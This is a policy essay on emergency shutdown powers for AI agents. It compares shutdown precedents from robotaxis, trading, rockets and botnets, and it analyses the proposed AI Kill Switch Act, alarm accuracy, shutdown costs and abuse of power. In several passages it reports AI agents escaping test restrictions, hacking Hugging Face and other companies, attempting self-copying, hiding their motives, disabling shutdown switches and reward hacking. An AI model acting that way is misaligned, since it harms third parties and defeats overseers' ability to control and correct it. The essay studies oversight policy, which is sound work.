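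California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October. The main grounds in the DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV alleged that Cruise had not disclosed the attempt to pull over. Cruise replied that it had shown the agency the full video, according to Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023). In November 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report about the crash with federal regulators, which makes the DMV's distrust look reasonable.

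The 22 days between the crash and the suspension show how much an emergency power depends on what the company tells officials. Once the DMV ordered the suspension, it didn't need to act on the cars directly, because Cruise took them off the road. Cruise soon halted its driverless service in the rest of the country too, although the order applied only in California.

Before the suspension, the DMV had asked Cruise to cut its fleet by half after an incident involving one of its cars and a fire truck, InsideEVs reported. The suspension had no set length, and Cruise could continue testing with a safety driver in the car. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had returned to driverless service in California.

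California has since written more detailed powers, which its DMV announced on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The most unusual is emergency geofencing, in which a local emergency official sends the company an electronic message marking an area that its cars must leave or avoid.

The rule in the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* gives the company two minutes from receiving the message to direct its fleet, though a car stuck in traffic might take longer to get out. Once an official asks to use the system, the company has 30 business days to supply whatever is needed to connect. The two-minute response is possible because both sides set up the channel before the emergency.

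The official doesn't have to show that the cars are faulty, since avoiding a few streets for a while is a small burden on the company. The DMV needs stronger grounds for more severe measures. If it finds an imminent hazard, it can immediately suspend the permit, cut the number of cars, their area or their hours, or require a person on board. In 2023, it could suspend a permit immediately just by determining that the cars were "not safe for the public's operation." For many less urgent problems, it must now give 30 days' notice before a suspension.

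After an immediate suspension, the company has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request. The suspension stays in force in the meantime, and the company has to show why it should end. The DMV lifts the suspension once the company has dealt with the problem to the department's satisfaction. The House bill has no comparable provision for a restart.

Geofencing also suggests a kind of order that the AI bills barely consider. Officials could tell a developer to keep its agents away from a particular target, such as a hospital's network, without stopping their other work. If anyone had known in July whose agents were attacking Hugging Face, ordering OpenAI to block all contact with that company might have ended the attack while the tests continued. But the developer would need a filter that its agents couldn't get around, and OpenAI's agents had already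 found several ways past their restrictions.

Robotaxis are still much easier to supervise than AI agents. A few companies with permits run them, each car has a license plate, and a police officer can see when a car violates the order.

### Automated trading

Stock markets contain many fast programs with different owners, and a faulty one can do damage before any official hears of it. Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructs what happened.

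Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, and a technician missed one of them. That server still had a function named Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg was supposed to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold as many shares as the customer wanted, but a change in 2005 had disabled the part that counted them. The new code reused a signal that had once switched Power Peg on. When customers' orders arrived with that signal, the missed server ran Power Peg and kept sending orders to the market after the customers' orders had been filled.

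Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, at nearly 1,500 a second. It lost more than $10 million a minute on average. Before the market opened, another system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error with Power Peg. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned. Its staff looked for the fault while the system went on trading, and in one attempted repair they made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This let incoming orders activate Power Peg on those servers too. One measure in the House bill is returning a model to an earlier version. Knight's experience shows that the earlier version may be the dangerous one, so engineers should test it in advance.

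The SEC's market access rule had already required Knight to control this risk since July 2011. The rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits. Chief executives must certify each year that the controls comply. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the rule, but their assessment mostly checked that existing controls worked as intended and didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

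This is a warning about capability duties for AI developers, because a company can sign a certificate, believe it, and still be unable to stop its own system. Knight settled the SEC's first case under the rule for $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings. The fine was less than 3% of the $460 million the firm had already lost. If the risk of such a loss wasn't enough incentive to prepare, the prospect of a fine probably wouldn't have been either. Drills might have revealed the missing procedure.

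European rules put a second switch outside the firm. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its open orders on every market it uses. The companion rules for trading venues, such as stock exchanges, are on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. A venue must be able to suspend a member's access, including at the request of the public authority that supervises the market. It must also be able to cancel the member's open orders in three situations:

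- the member asks for help because it can't cancel them itself
- the order book contains erroneous duplicates
- the venue or the authority has suspended the member

A public authority can have a trading venue stop a firm's trading programs even if the firm refuses or has lost control of them. The authority needs no equipment inside the firm, because every order must pass through the venue. The venue must also limit how many orders each member can send per second, generate alerts within five seconds of a problem, and regularly test its mechanisms for halting trading.

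Cancelling open orders doesn't reverse completed trades. A European venue might have cut off a firm like Knight sooner, but the firm would still have held the shares it had already bought.

Markets can also stop everyone at once. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, US exchanges normally halt share trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 15-minute halt happened four times in March 2020. Nobody has to find the program responsible or persuade an official, and traders know in advance when they can start again. Gruetzemacher's proposal for automatic circuit breakers applies the same idea to accidents among AI agents.

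A trigger would be harder to choose for agents than for stock markets. A share index measures trouble across the whole market, but there is no comparable measure of the harm agents are doing across the internet. Agents also don't all pass through a central exchange, although a company that runs a model's inference comes close to being one for the agents it serves.

### Rockets

Spaceflight comes much closer to having a government-held kill switch. At US government launch sites, a range safety officer who works for the military, not the launch company, has traditionally been able to destroy a rocket in flight. When the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, an Air Force officer destroyed its two boosters, which were still flying.

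The FAA defines a flight safety system as one that protects the public by bringing a vehicle's flight to a controlled end. The system can break up the vehicle or cut its engines so that it can land. The FAA's older launch rules require the traditional arrangement, in which a flight safety official sends a radio command and a receiver on the rocket carries it out. The agency accepts a government range's system in place of the launch company's if it has found the range's system satisfactory.

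Before a rocket launch, safety staff set limits on where the rocket may fly, based on where its debris would fall. If it crosses one of those limits, a safety officer ends the flight. The officer doesn't have to know which part failed, argue with the company or weigh the value of the satellite on board. Ships and aircraft have already been told to keep clear, so destroying the rocket is usually much safer than letting it continue.

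Many rockets now carry a computer that tracks their position and speed and automatically ends the flight if they break a rule that the authorities approved before launch. SpaceX has used such a system on its Falcon 9 since 2017. The system needs fewer people and less radio equipment on the ground, and it can react faster than a person. Using it also moves the switch from a government control room to a machine that the company builds and installs.

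Triggering a shutdown automatically doesn't guarantee a quick stop. On the first full test flight of SpaceX's Starship in April 2023, the onboard system fired its explosives, but the rocket took around 40 seconds to break up. After an accident like this, the company investigates under the FAA's supervision and needs the agency's agreement to fly again. The FAA identified 63 corrective actions, and Starship next flew that November.

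For AI agents, regulators could also approve rules in advance and have a machine apply them, but the limits would be harder to define. A rocket's position can be measured, so it is easy to tell when the rocket has gone too far. Whether an agent is attacking a company or carrying out an authorized security test may depend on a contract that the monitoring software doesn't have. A rocket flight also lasts only minutes, and ending it doesn't cut customers off from a service they use every day. An automatic rule for agents would make more sense for narrow limits that software can check, such as a ban on contacting certain networks.

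### Botnets

Police operations against botnets are the closest precedent for a state stopping many copies of a program. The copies run on other people's computers in many countries, usually without the owners' knowledge.

Emotet was malware that spread mainly through email and let other criminals install their own software on infected computers. It appears to have infected about 1.6 million computers between April 2020 and January 2021, including more than 45,000 in the United States, according to the US Department of Justice. American authorities could therefore reach only about 3% of the infected computers within their own country. Authorities from eight countries took part in the operation that seized control of Emotet's servers in January 2021, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021).

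The police used Emotet's own update system. They replaced the malware on a seized server with a file they had written, and infected computers collected it at their next scheduled update. The file stopped the criminals from communicating with those computers. In late April, a module from Germany's federal police uninstalled Emotet from the computers, according to Tech Newsday's *Emotet Malware Removed Worldwide By Law Enforcement Agencies* (2021). The operation didn't remove other malware that Emotet had already let in.

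The American court played a smaller part than the foreign police. In *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*, Blair Newman applied for a warrant for the FBI to search infected computers and told the court that a foreign agency had already replaced the file. In effect, a foreign police force was changing software on American machines. Few people objected to the removal of malware, but a government that changed another country's commercial AI agents in this way would face a serious dispute.

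Criminals used another botnet to rebuild Emotet in November 2021, about ten months after police took it down. Police had disconnected the infected computers but had not caught everyone who knew how to run it. Open-weight models would present the same problem, because people with copies of the weights could run a model again after a regulator shut it down.

A later operation in the United States went further. It targeted PlugX, malware that hackers working for the Chinese government used to steal information. Sekoia, a French security company, found a way to send infected computers a command that would make the malware delete itself. Courthouse News reported that Sekoia had discovered the control server in September 2023 and that French police had taken over the infrastructure by July 2024. Using the command on thousands of strangers' computers required legal authority from police and courts.

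The FBI removed PlugX malware from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. It tested the deletion command to check that it would work without affecting other functions or collecting the computers' contents. From August 2024 it obtained nine warrants, the last of which expired on 3 January 2025. Owners learned of the operation afterwards through their internet providers, because the hackers might have changed the malware if the FBI had told owners in advance, according to TechTarget's *FBI removes Chinese PlugX malware from 4,258 U.S. computers*.

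That secrecy would be useful against an AI agent that might resist being stopped, but the pace would be too slow. Sixteen months passed between Sekoia's discovery and the end of the American operation, even though the malware had its own delete command, which a rogue agent might not have. Police would also have to be more careful about what else they broke. Nobody loses a legitimate service when malware is deleted, but an agent may be doing useful work for the computer's owner while it harms someone else.

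### How normal is an outside switch?

The table sets the six precedents side by side.

| Activity | Who can decide to stop it | How the stop happens | What evidence it takes | How it restarts | Main difference from AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | Operators, automatic systems or the NRC | The plant inserts its control rods | A reading past its limit, or adequate evidence for an immediate NRC order | The operator restarts; after an NRC shutdown, the agency must agree | Fewer than 100 reactors, all licensed and at fixed sites |
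| Boeing 737 MAX | Airlines or each country's aviation authority | Airlines keep the planes on the ground | Signs that two crashes might share a cause | Repairs, retraining and the authority's approval | Registered planes that nobody can copy |
| California robotaxis | The company, the DMV or, for one area, an emergency official | The company withdraws or redirects its cars | An imminent hazard for most urgent measures; a public safety issue for geofencing | The DMV accepts that the company has fixed the problem | A few companies with permits, running visible cars |
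| Automated trading in the EU | The firm, the venue or the supervising authority | The firm or venue cancels open orders; the venue can cut off access | Faulty orders, a technical failure or a suspension | The venue restores access | All orders pass through a venue |
| US rocket launches | A range safety officer or an onboard computer | Explosives or an engine cutoff end the flight | The rocket crosses a preset limit | An investigation and the FAA's agreement to another launch | Short flights with measurable limits |
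| Botnets | Police, with a court's permission where the law requires it | Police send a file or command through the malware's own channels | In the United States, enough to obtain a warrant | Criminals may rebuild it | No legitimate user depends on it |

In these industries, an outside body can normally order a stop, but the operator controls the machinery. Reactor operators carry out orders from the NRC, airlines from the FAA's aviation staff, and robotaxi companies from California's DMV. Telephone companies likewise carry out government-ordered internet shutdowns. In European markets, the trading venue can carry out the stop. The automatic refinery systems that Feldgoise and colleagues mention also belong to the plant.

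Officials operate the switch themselves only at some rocket launches, where a range safety officer may have seconds to act, and against botnets, whose criminal operators won't obey an order. A commercial AI agent usually has a developer who can receive an order and customers whom a badly handled shutdown would harm. The precedents therefore support using shutdown orders for most commercial systems and, as a backup, going through whoever runs the servers. They also give some support to direct state action against agents that criminals run or that nobody will admit to owning.

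A sceptic could object that these six precedents are selective. Ordinary software can also cause major disruption, and no US agency has a standing emergency power to order it switched off. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. CrowdStrike itself withdrew the update after 78 minutes. No regulator could have acted much faster, but by then the computers had already crashed and many needed repair by hand.

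Part of the debate is whether AI agents are more like reactors or ordinary software. Most agents that book travel or answer customers' questions are much more like ordinary software. The comparison with dangerous industries is stronger for models that can break into other companies' systems or help someone make a weapon, where a quick reaction from the developer may not be enough.

Regulators of licensed industries also have information about a technology before an emergency, which a shutdown law alone would not give AI regulators. Before the first emergency, the FAA had certified the MAX and knew which airlines flew it, and the DMV had received a description of Cruise's cars and where they would operate. That knowledge took years of inspections, applications and reports to build. The House bill relies on technical requirements and incident reports, and does not require companies to obtain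 a license before they start. An official using the bill to stop an unfamiliar population of agents might begin with little more information than the police had when they first went looking for Emotet.

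## When is a shutdown justified, and what does a mistaken one cost?

Officials with the power to order a shutdown can err by waiting for proof while agents do harm, or by stopping agents that were doing nothing dangerous and cutting off the people who rely on them. Which mistake they make more often depends partly on the trigger, the event or finding that allows them to act.

### What counts as an incident?

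The *AI Kill Switch Act*, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, allows an emergency order only after a "covered incident". The table lists the four kinds, with rough estimates of who would notice each one and when.

| Covered incident | Who would probably notice first | How soon | Before or after the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down | Whoever gave the instruction | Minutes, if they check that the system stopped | Often before |
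| Unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage | Victims, hospitals, insurers | Hours for one accident, months for many small losses | After |
| Concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism | The developer, by comparing separate records | Days, months or never | Often before |
| Loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend | The developer or a victim | Minutes to months | Either |

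Interference with a shutdown is easy to recognize, but it can't justify the first attempt to stop a system, because it happens only once someone has tried. If agents have blocked their own developer's shutdown, sending the developer another order may achieve little. The draft doesn't require the interference to come from the AI, so officials could also have grounds to act if an employee or hacker blocked a shutdown.

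The damage test gives officials the firmest evidence, but only after the harm has happened. It also works better for one large accident than for small losses spread across many agents. If a fault in 10 million personal agents cost each user $10, the total would be $100 million, but few users would complain and the developer might need months to add up the losses.

An AI model's attempt to conceal its behavior can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt, but only if someone detects the attempt. According to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*, AI models have already tried to copy themselves across the internet, hide their motives and disable a switch. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay from the Canary Institute, warns that developers can train a model only against the misbehavior they detect, which tends to favor misbehavior that is harder to see. A year without reports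 of misbehavior could therefore mean that models had become either safer or better at hiding it.

Loss of control is the broadest of the four. Its definition covers any unintended goal, and its examples include a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights. In its technical report on the July incident, OpenAI writes that all current frontier models engage in reward hacking, or earning a high score in a way the developer didn't intend, such as by looking up the answers to a test. A coding agent that cheated like this on a customer's project might count as out of control, though hardly anyone would want to shut down a model for it. The main restraint on officials would be the rule that an order must be proportionate.

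It is unclear how far the definition covers misuse. If a terrorist uses an agent to plan an attack, the agent is pursuing a goal that its operator intended but its developer did not. If the operator's intention is enough for the goal to count as intended, officials might not be able to shut the agent down until people had died.

### Why does the bill exclude testing?

Nothing that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" counts as a covered incident. This exclusion is sensible because testers deliberately try to make models resist shutdown or hide what they are doing, and a law that treated every success as an emergency would discourage companies from testing for this behavior.

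But the exclusion has no clear exception for tests that get out of control, so it might also cover the Hugging Face break-in, which began during a test. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* pointed this out on the day the sponsors introduced the bill, and TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* reached a similar conclusion.

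According to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during testing, and Google has revealed that its Gemini model hacked three companies during testing in May. Developers often test their newest models with fewer safeguards than their products have, so the exclusion for testing could leave out some of their riskiest work.

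Congress could write a narrower exclusion. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, has a similar category called a "critical safety incident", which developers would have to report within 72 hours, according to the Canary Institute's essay. The category excludes a model's deception of its developer only in an evaluation designed to provoke deception, and it has no testing exclusion for loss of control. The essay, written by a non-lawyer, interprets the bill as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment, but recommends that Congress define loss of control to make this certain.

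A shutdown would require more than a reportable incident. The Office of Representative Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a separate power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model, including one that a company uses only internally, after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The attack on Hugging Face might not have met that standard, in which case the bill would have given officials an early report but no power to act on it.

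### Harm, risk or capability?

Officials can act earlier, but on weaker evidence, if the trigger is a credible risk rather than actual harm. The House kill-switch bill uses both triggers. The graduated measures that CISA must consider requiring would apply when there is "evidence of a credible risk" of an incident, but officials can issue an emergency order only after an incident has occurred. A company might therefore slow its agents in response to a warning sign before officials could order it to do so.

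The *FRONTIER Act* lets officials act on risk but defines that risk vaguely. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk must be foreseeable and material. The bill doesn't specify how likely the catastrophe must be, so one official might act on a 2% chance while another might wait for 50%.

Officials could also restrict any model that scored above a set level on a test of, for example, hacking ability. They could act before any harm occurred, and developers would know the limit in advance. But a highly capable model may be behaving well, and the tests may be poor. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that evaluators have no agreed methods for measuring loss of control, or even a model's ability to help with cyber, chemical, biological or nuclear attacks. Incidents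 are also hard to define. The institute adds that the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks.

Capability tests are more useful for deciding what safeguards and monitoring a model needs before release than for deciding when to shut it down. In an emergency, officials will mostly have to rely on warning signs, most of which will probably be false alarms.

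### How many alarms would be real?

Suppose, for illustration, that a monitor checks a population of agents every day and that a real emergency occurs on one day in 1,000. The monitor raises an alarm on 95% of emergency days and 2% of other days.

Over 100,000 days there would be 100 emergencies, and the monitor would catch 95 of them. On the other 99,900 days it would raise 1,998 false alarms. Of the 2,093 total alarms, 95 would be real, or about 4.5%. The monitor is fairly accurate, but most of its alarms would be false because ordinary days vastly outnumber emergencies.

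A second check would help screen out false alarms. Suppose investigators using separate evidence confirm 95% of the real emergencies and mistakenly confirm 2% of the false alarms. They would confirm about 90 real emergencies and 40 false alarms, so about 69% of confirmed alarms would be real. They would also dismiss about five real emergencies. If they relied on the same logs as the monitor, they would probably repeat more of its mistakes.

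Officials must also decide what the agents should do while the investigators work. In the earlier example, a shutdown cost society $200 million and a disaster cost $10 billion. Suppose officials can also order a brief pause that costs $2 million and prevents the disaster until the investigators finish.

| Response to each alarm (illustrative figures) | Average cost per alarm |
|---|---|
| Ignore it | $454 million |
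| Shut down at once | $200 million |
| Keep the agents running during the check; half of disasters strike before it ends | $251 million |
| Keep the agents running during the check; a tenth of disasters strike before it ends | $78 million |
| Pause the agents during the check, then shut down if investigators confirm the alarm | $37 million |

Ignoring alarms is the most expensive choice here, even though most are false. Pausing first costs less than a fifth as much as shutting down every time. The main argument for graduated response is that a pause gives investigators time to find out whether a shutdown is necessary.

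A pause can't stop some dangers. For example, an agent that has already copied itself to other machines may keep spreading while its developer slows the original. If no pause would work, officials have to choose between shutting the agents down immediately and letting them run during the check. On these figures, they should shut the agents down immediately if more than about 38% of disasters would strike before the check ended.

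The speed of the harm therefore matters as well as its probability. If agents are sending slightly wrong invoices, a company can spend a week finding out why. According to OpenAI, its agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July and had gained administrator-level access across several groups of machines by the next day. The Decoder reports that METR acknowledges a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. Officials would often have to act before either investigation was finished.

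OpenAI's new rule for pausing activity after a severe alert suits internal tests because a needless pause does little harm there. If the same rule applied to a model that hospitals were using, a needless pause would do much more harm.

These conclusions also depend on how rare emergencies are. If one occurred on one day in 100,000, about one alarm in 2,100 would be real. The expected loss from ignoring an alarm would be about $5 million, so a $200 million shutdown would not be justified. Nobody knows the true rate. LawAI cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behavior. Presumably very few were emergencies, so officials who ordered a shutdown after every such incident would nearly always be wrong.

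### What would a shutdown interrupt?

An agent drafting a report can stop at almost any point, but stopping one partway through payroll may leave half the staff unpaid, and someone then has to find out which half before restarting it. Engineers can limit this by making the agent save its progress regularly and ensuring that each transaction either finishes or reverses completely. A shutdown order could give agents a few minutes to reach a safe stopping point, unless they might use that time to do more harm.

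Tasks that a model has already queued may also continue after it goes offline, according to A-Team Insight, a financial technology publication. For example, a trading agent could leave behind an order to sell shares at a certain price, and it could no longer cancel the order if conditions changed.

Some agents can't be stopped safely until a person or another system takes over, such as those balancing an electricity network from second to second or defending a hospital's computers against an attack. During the July break-in, Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model running on its own servers, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). A shutdown order to an American developer would not have affected that copy, but it could cut off a security team using a hosted American model in the middle of an attack.

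A hospital might use one model to schedule operations, summarize records and answer the phone, so a single shutdown order could disrupt all three. The House bill requires emergency orders to be proportionate, but it doesn't explicitly require the Secretary to weigh the risk to critical infrastructure before issuing one. Congress could add this requirement in a sentence.

### What the CrowdStrike outage cost

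The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024, in which widely used software suddenly failed, is a better guide to the harm of losing an AI system that customers have depended on for years than the June shutdown of Fable. Fable was three days old when it was shut down, so its shutdown provides little evidence about that harm.

CrowdStrike's security software works deep inside Windows, so a faulty update prevented many computers from restarting normally. The 8.5 million computers that crashed made up less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals.

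Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at about $500 million. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals they examined, including in services that staff use directly to care for patients. Parametrix, which insures businesses against cloud outages, estimated that the Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, had lost $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of it.

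Under the kill-switch bill, an incident that causes $100 million in economic damage can justify an emergency order. A mistaken shutdown on the scale of the CrowdStrike outage would do more than 50 times as much damage.

The comparison with the CrowdStrike outage exaggerates some of the harm an AI shutdown would do. Technicians had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand, and about 3% of those running CrowdStrike's software were still offline six days later. A developer can restore a hosted model from one place. Officials could also warn hospitals before a planned shutdown or exempt them from it. But a shutdown order could last for weeks, as the restrictions on Fable did.

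### Earlier models and manual work

An earlier version of the same model is often the simplest fallback. It probably already works with the customer's software, and the developer may be able to switch to it within minutes. But it may share the newer version's fault. Another developer's model is less likely to have that fault, but it may respond differently to the same instructions, so a company should test it before an emergency.

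Even a short shutdown can cause weeks of delay if too few people still know how to do the agents' work. Suppose a hospital's agents handle all of its bookings and the remaining staff can handle only a fifth of them. After a five-day shutdown, four days' worth of bookings would be waiting. If the restored agents could process bookings 25% faster than new ones arrived, they would need another 16 days to catch up.

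Consultants have been telling companies to prepare. Gartner responded to the June shutdown by advising technology chiefs to ask their boards for money to make switching between models easier. After Lieu introduced his bill, Gartner's *How the New “Kill Switch” Act Demands a New Approach* urged companies to build systems that don't depend on a single supplier. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) recommends a backup that can move to another model immediately. Capgemini suggests that a company work out what depends on each agent, what losing it would cost, who has authority to stop it and whether it needs an immediate backup. The company should then pay to maintain and test any backup it needs.

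The advice is sensible, though consultancies have an interest in selling such work. Companies can put some of it into contracts. Nikki Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, told TechTarget that some companies are already asking suppliers for kill-switch controls. She thinks companies also need to decide when and how far to use those controls, so that they reduce risk without crippling a tool they have paid for.

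Backups can also defeat a shutdown. A-Team Insight warns that if a British data centre goes offline, a financial firm's traffic may move to another region and its backup systems may start. This automatic switching is useful if the fault lies in the data centre or in one model, but it could let agents with dangerous instructions or stolen passwords carry on elsewhere. An order should specify which services may move to a backup and which must stay off.

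### When stopping becomes unthinkable

As people rely more on AI, a shutdown costs more and the threat of one becomes less believable. In the earlier example, officials weighing a $200 million shutdown against a $10 billion disaster should order the shutdown once the chance of disaster passes 2%. If growing dependence raised the cost of a shutdown to $5 billion, roughly Parametrix's estimate for the CrowdStrike outage, that threshold would rise to 50%.

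A developer that knew this would have less reason to fear an order and more reason to build its agents deeply into hospitals and power companies, since that would make the agents harder to switch off. Large banks can benefit similarly when governments rescue them because their failure would hurt everyone else. Vermeer told Hall that incentives are "just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown disrupts operations and weakens a company's competitive position.

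Dependence on an agent can also make a disaster worse, which is a reason to act sooner. An agent that runs a city's water supply can do more harm than one that books restaurants. If the possible loss and the harm from stopping the agent both rose 25-fold, the threshold would remain at 2%. But the two need not rise together, because a model could become essential to millions of offices without becoming much more dangerous.

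Backups can help keep the threat of a shutdown believable. If tested backups cut the cost of a shutdown from $5 billion to $500 million, the probability of a $10 billion disaster needed to justify it would fall from 50% to 5%. Regulators could require hospitals and utilities to practise working without their main AI supplier, which would also show whether their backups worked. Narrow measures would probably remain believable for longer than full shutdowns. Officials who would never switch off a model that every hospital used might still order its developer to block its agents' payments for an hour.

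## How could the power be abused, and what would limit it?

The power to stop an AI system gives officials leverage over its developer and everyone who uses it. They could use that power to punish a company they dislike, help its rivals, silence people who organize through AI agents, or win concessions by merely threatening a shutdown. They could also gradually extend an emergency power to situations that aren't emergencies. The evidence for these dangers comes from officials' use of other powers.

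### Punishing a company

The clearest recent case began when the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted a contractual right to use Anthropic's Claude models for anything lawful. US defense agencies had used the models since 2024. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

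On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to label the company a "supply chain risk" and announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. No American company had received that label before, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank. Anthropic's models stayed online for everyone else, so this was not a shutdown, but the episode shows how officials may use a security power against an AI company they have quarrelled with.

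The formal decision of 3 March relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It won in one and lost in the other.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists her reasons. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo dated after two of the three actions she was reviewing. Days before the ban, Hegseth had proposed using a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. Just after the ban, his department was still negotiating with the company and said a deal was very close. Government lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

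On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the label under the second law, a broader procurement statute from 2018. The judges held, two to one, that a company can be a supply chain risk without any bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority thought the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", as quoted in Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

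The courts disagreed partly because the two laws define the risk differently, but they also disagreed about why officials had acted. A developer that suspects a shutdown order is revenge could have just as much trouble proving it.

The label remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

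Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, reasonably arguing that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, but she objected to penalties that went far beyond choosing another one.

The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* has since announced that California can separate its approval of suppliers from the federal process if it needs to. The announcement doesn't mention Anthropic or supply chain labels, but the order would let California judge for itself whether a company with such a label was fit to supply the state. A state can protect its own contracts this way, but it couldn't keep a model running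 for its residents after a federal shutdown order.

### Helping its rivals

When officials stop one company's model, its customers go to competitors, whether or not anyone intended that. The R Street Institute objects that the jailbreak behind the June order against Anthropic also worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government left alone. Rozenshtein reports that Hegseth celebrated the order, writing that each passing day proved he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon.

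That is evidence of hostility in the administration, but Hegseth didn't issue the order. Officials also said they treated Anthropic differently because its underlying model was more capable. Nothing public shows that they meant to help OpenAI. Such favoritism is hard to detect because a regulator can nearly always find some technical difference between two models.

### Silencing people

A campaign group might use agents to write its newsletter, schedule volunteers and answer supporters' questions. If officials suspended the group's account the week before an election, the damage could be as great as if they had closed its office. Under the House *AI Kill Switch Act*, officials could order a suspension only after a serious incident.

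Governments already cut people off from communications on a large scale. Access Now, a digital rights group, counted 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, including blocks on single services. Myanmar had 85 and India 84. Armed conflict was the most common trigger, followed by protests, and some governments cut connections during school exams to prevent cheating. Officials usually cite public safety, national security or the spread of false information, which are useful excuses because some of those dangers are real.

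Most of these governments had no switch of their own. They ordered phone companies to cut service, and the companies obeyed. A private company that holds the controls may therefore catch an official's honest mistakes, but it is much weaker protection against an official determined to misuse the power.

The United States has a secret procedure, Standard Operating Procedure 303, for cutting off mobile phone networks. After the London bombings of July 2005, the authorities in New York cut phone service in several tunnels in case someone used a phone to set off a bomb. The government adopted the procedure the following year. State officials can request a shutdown. A federal coordinating center then asks them a series of questions, which are not public, to establish that the shutdown is necessary, and passes the request to the phone companies.

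In August 2011 BART, the San Francisco area's transit agency, turned off mobile service in some of its stations to disrupt a protest over a police shooting. It controlled the equipment itself and didn't use Procedure 303, the federal procedure for such shutdowns. The episode prompted the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, to request the procedure's text in 2012. In 2013 a judge ordered the Department of Homeland Security to release it, but the D.C. Circuit reversed the order in 2015, accepting that disclosure could endanger lives. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2016, leaving the public with a heavily redacted version.

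There is no public evidence that officials have used Procedure 303 against a protest, but outsiders can't check whether the secret questions would rule that out. The coordinating center now belongs to CISA, the agency that would run the shutdown power in the House bill.

### Getting concessions by threat

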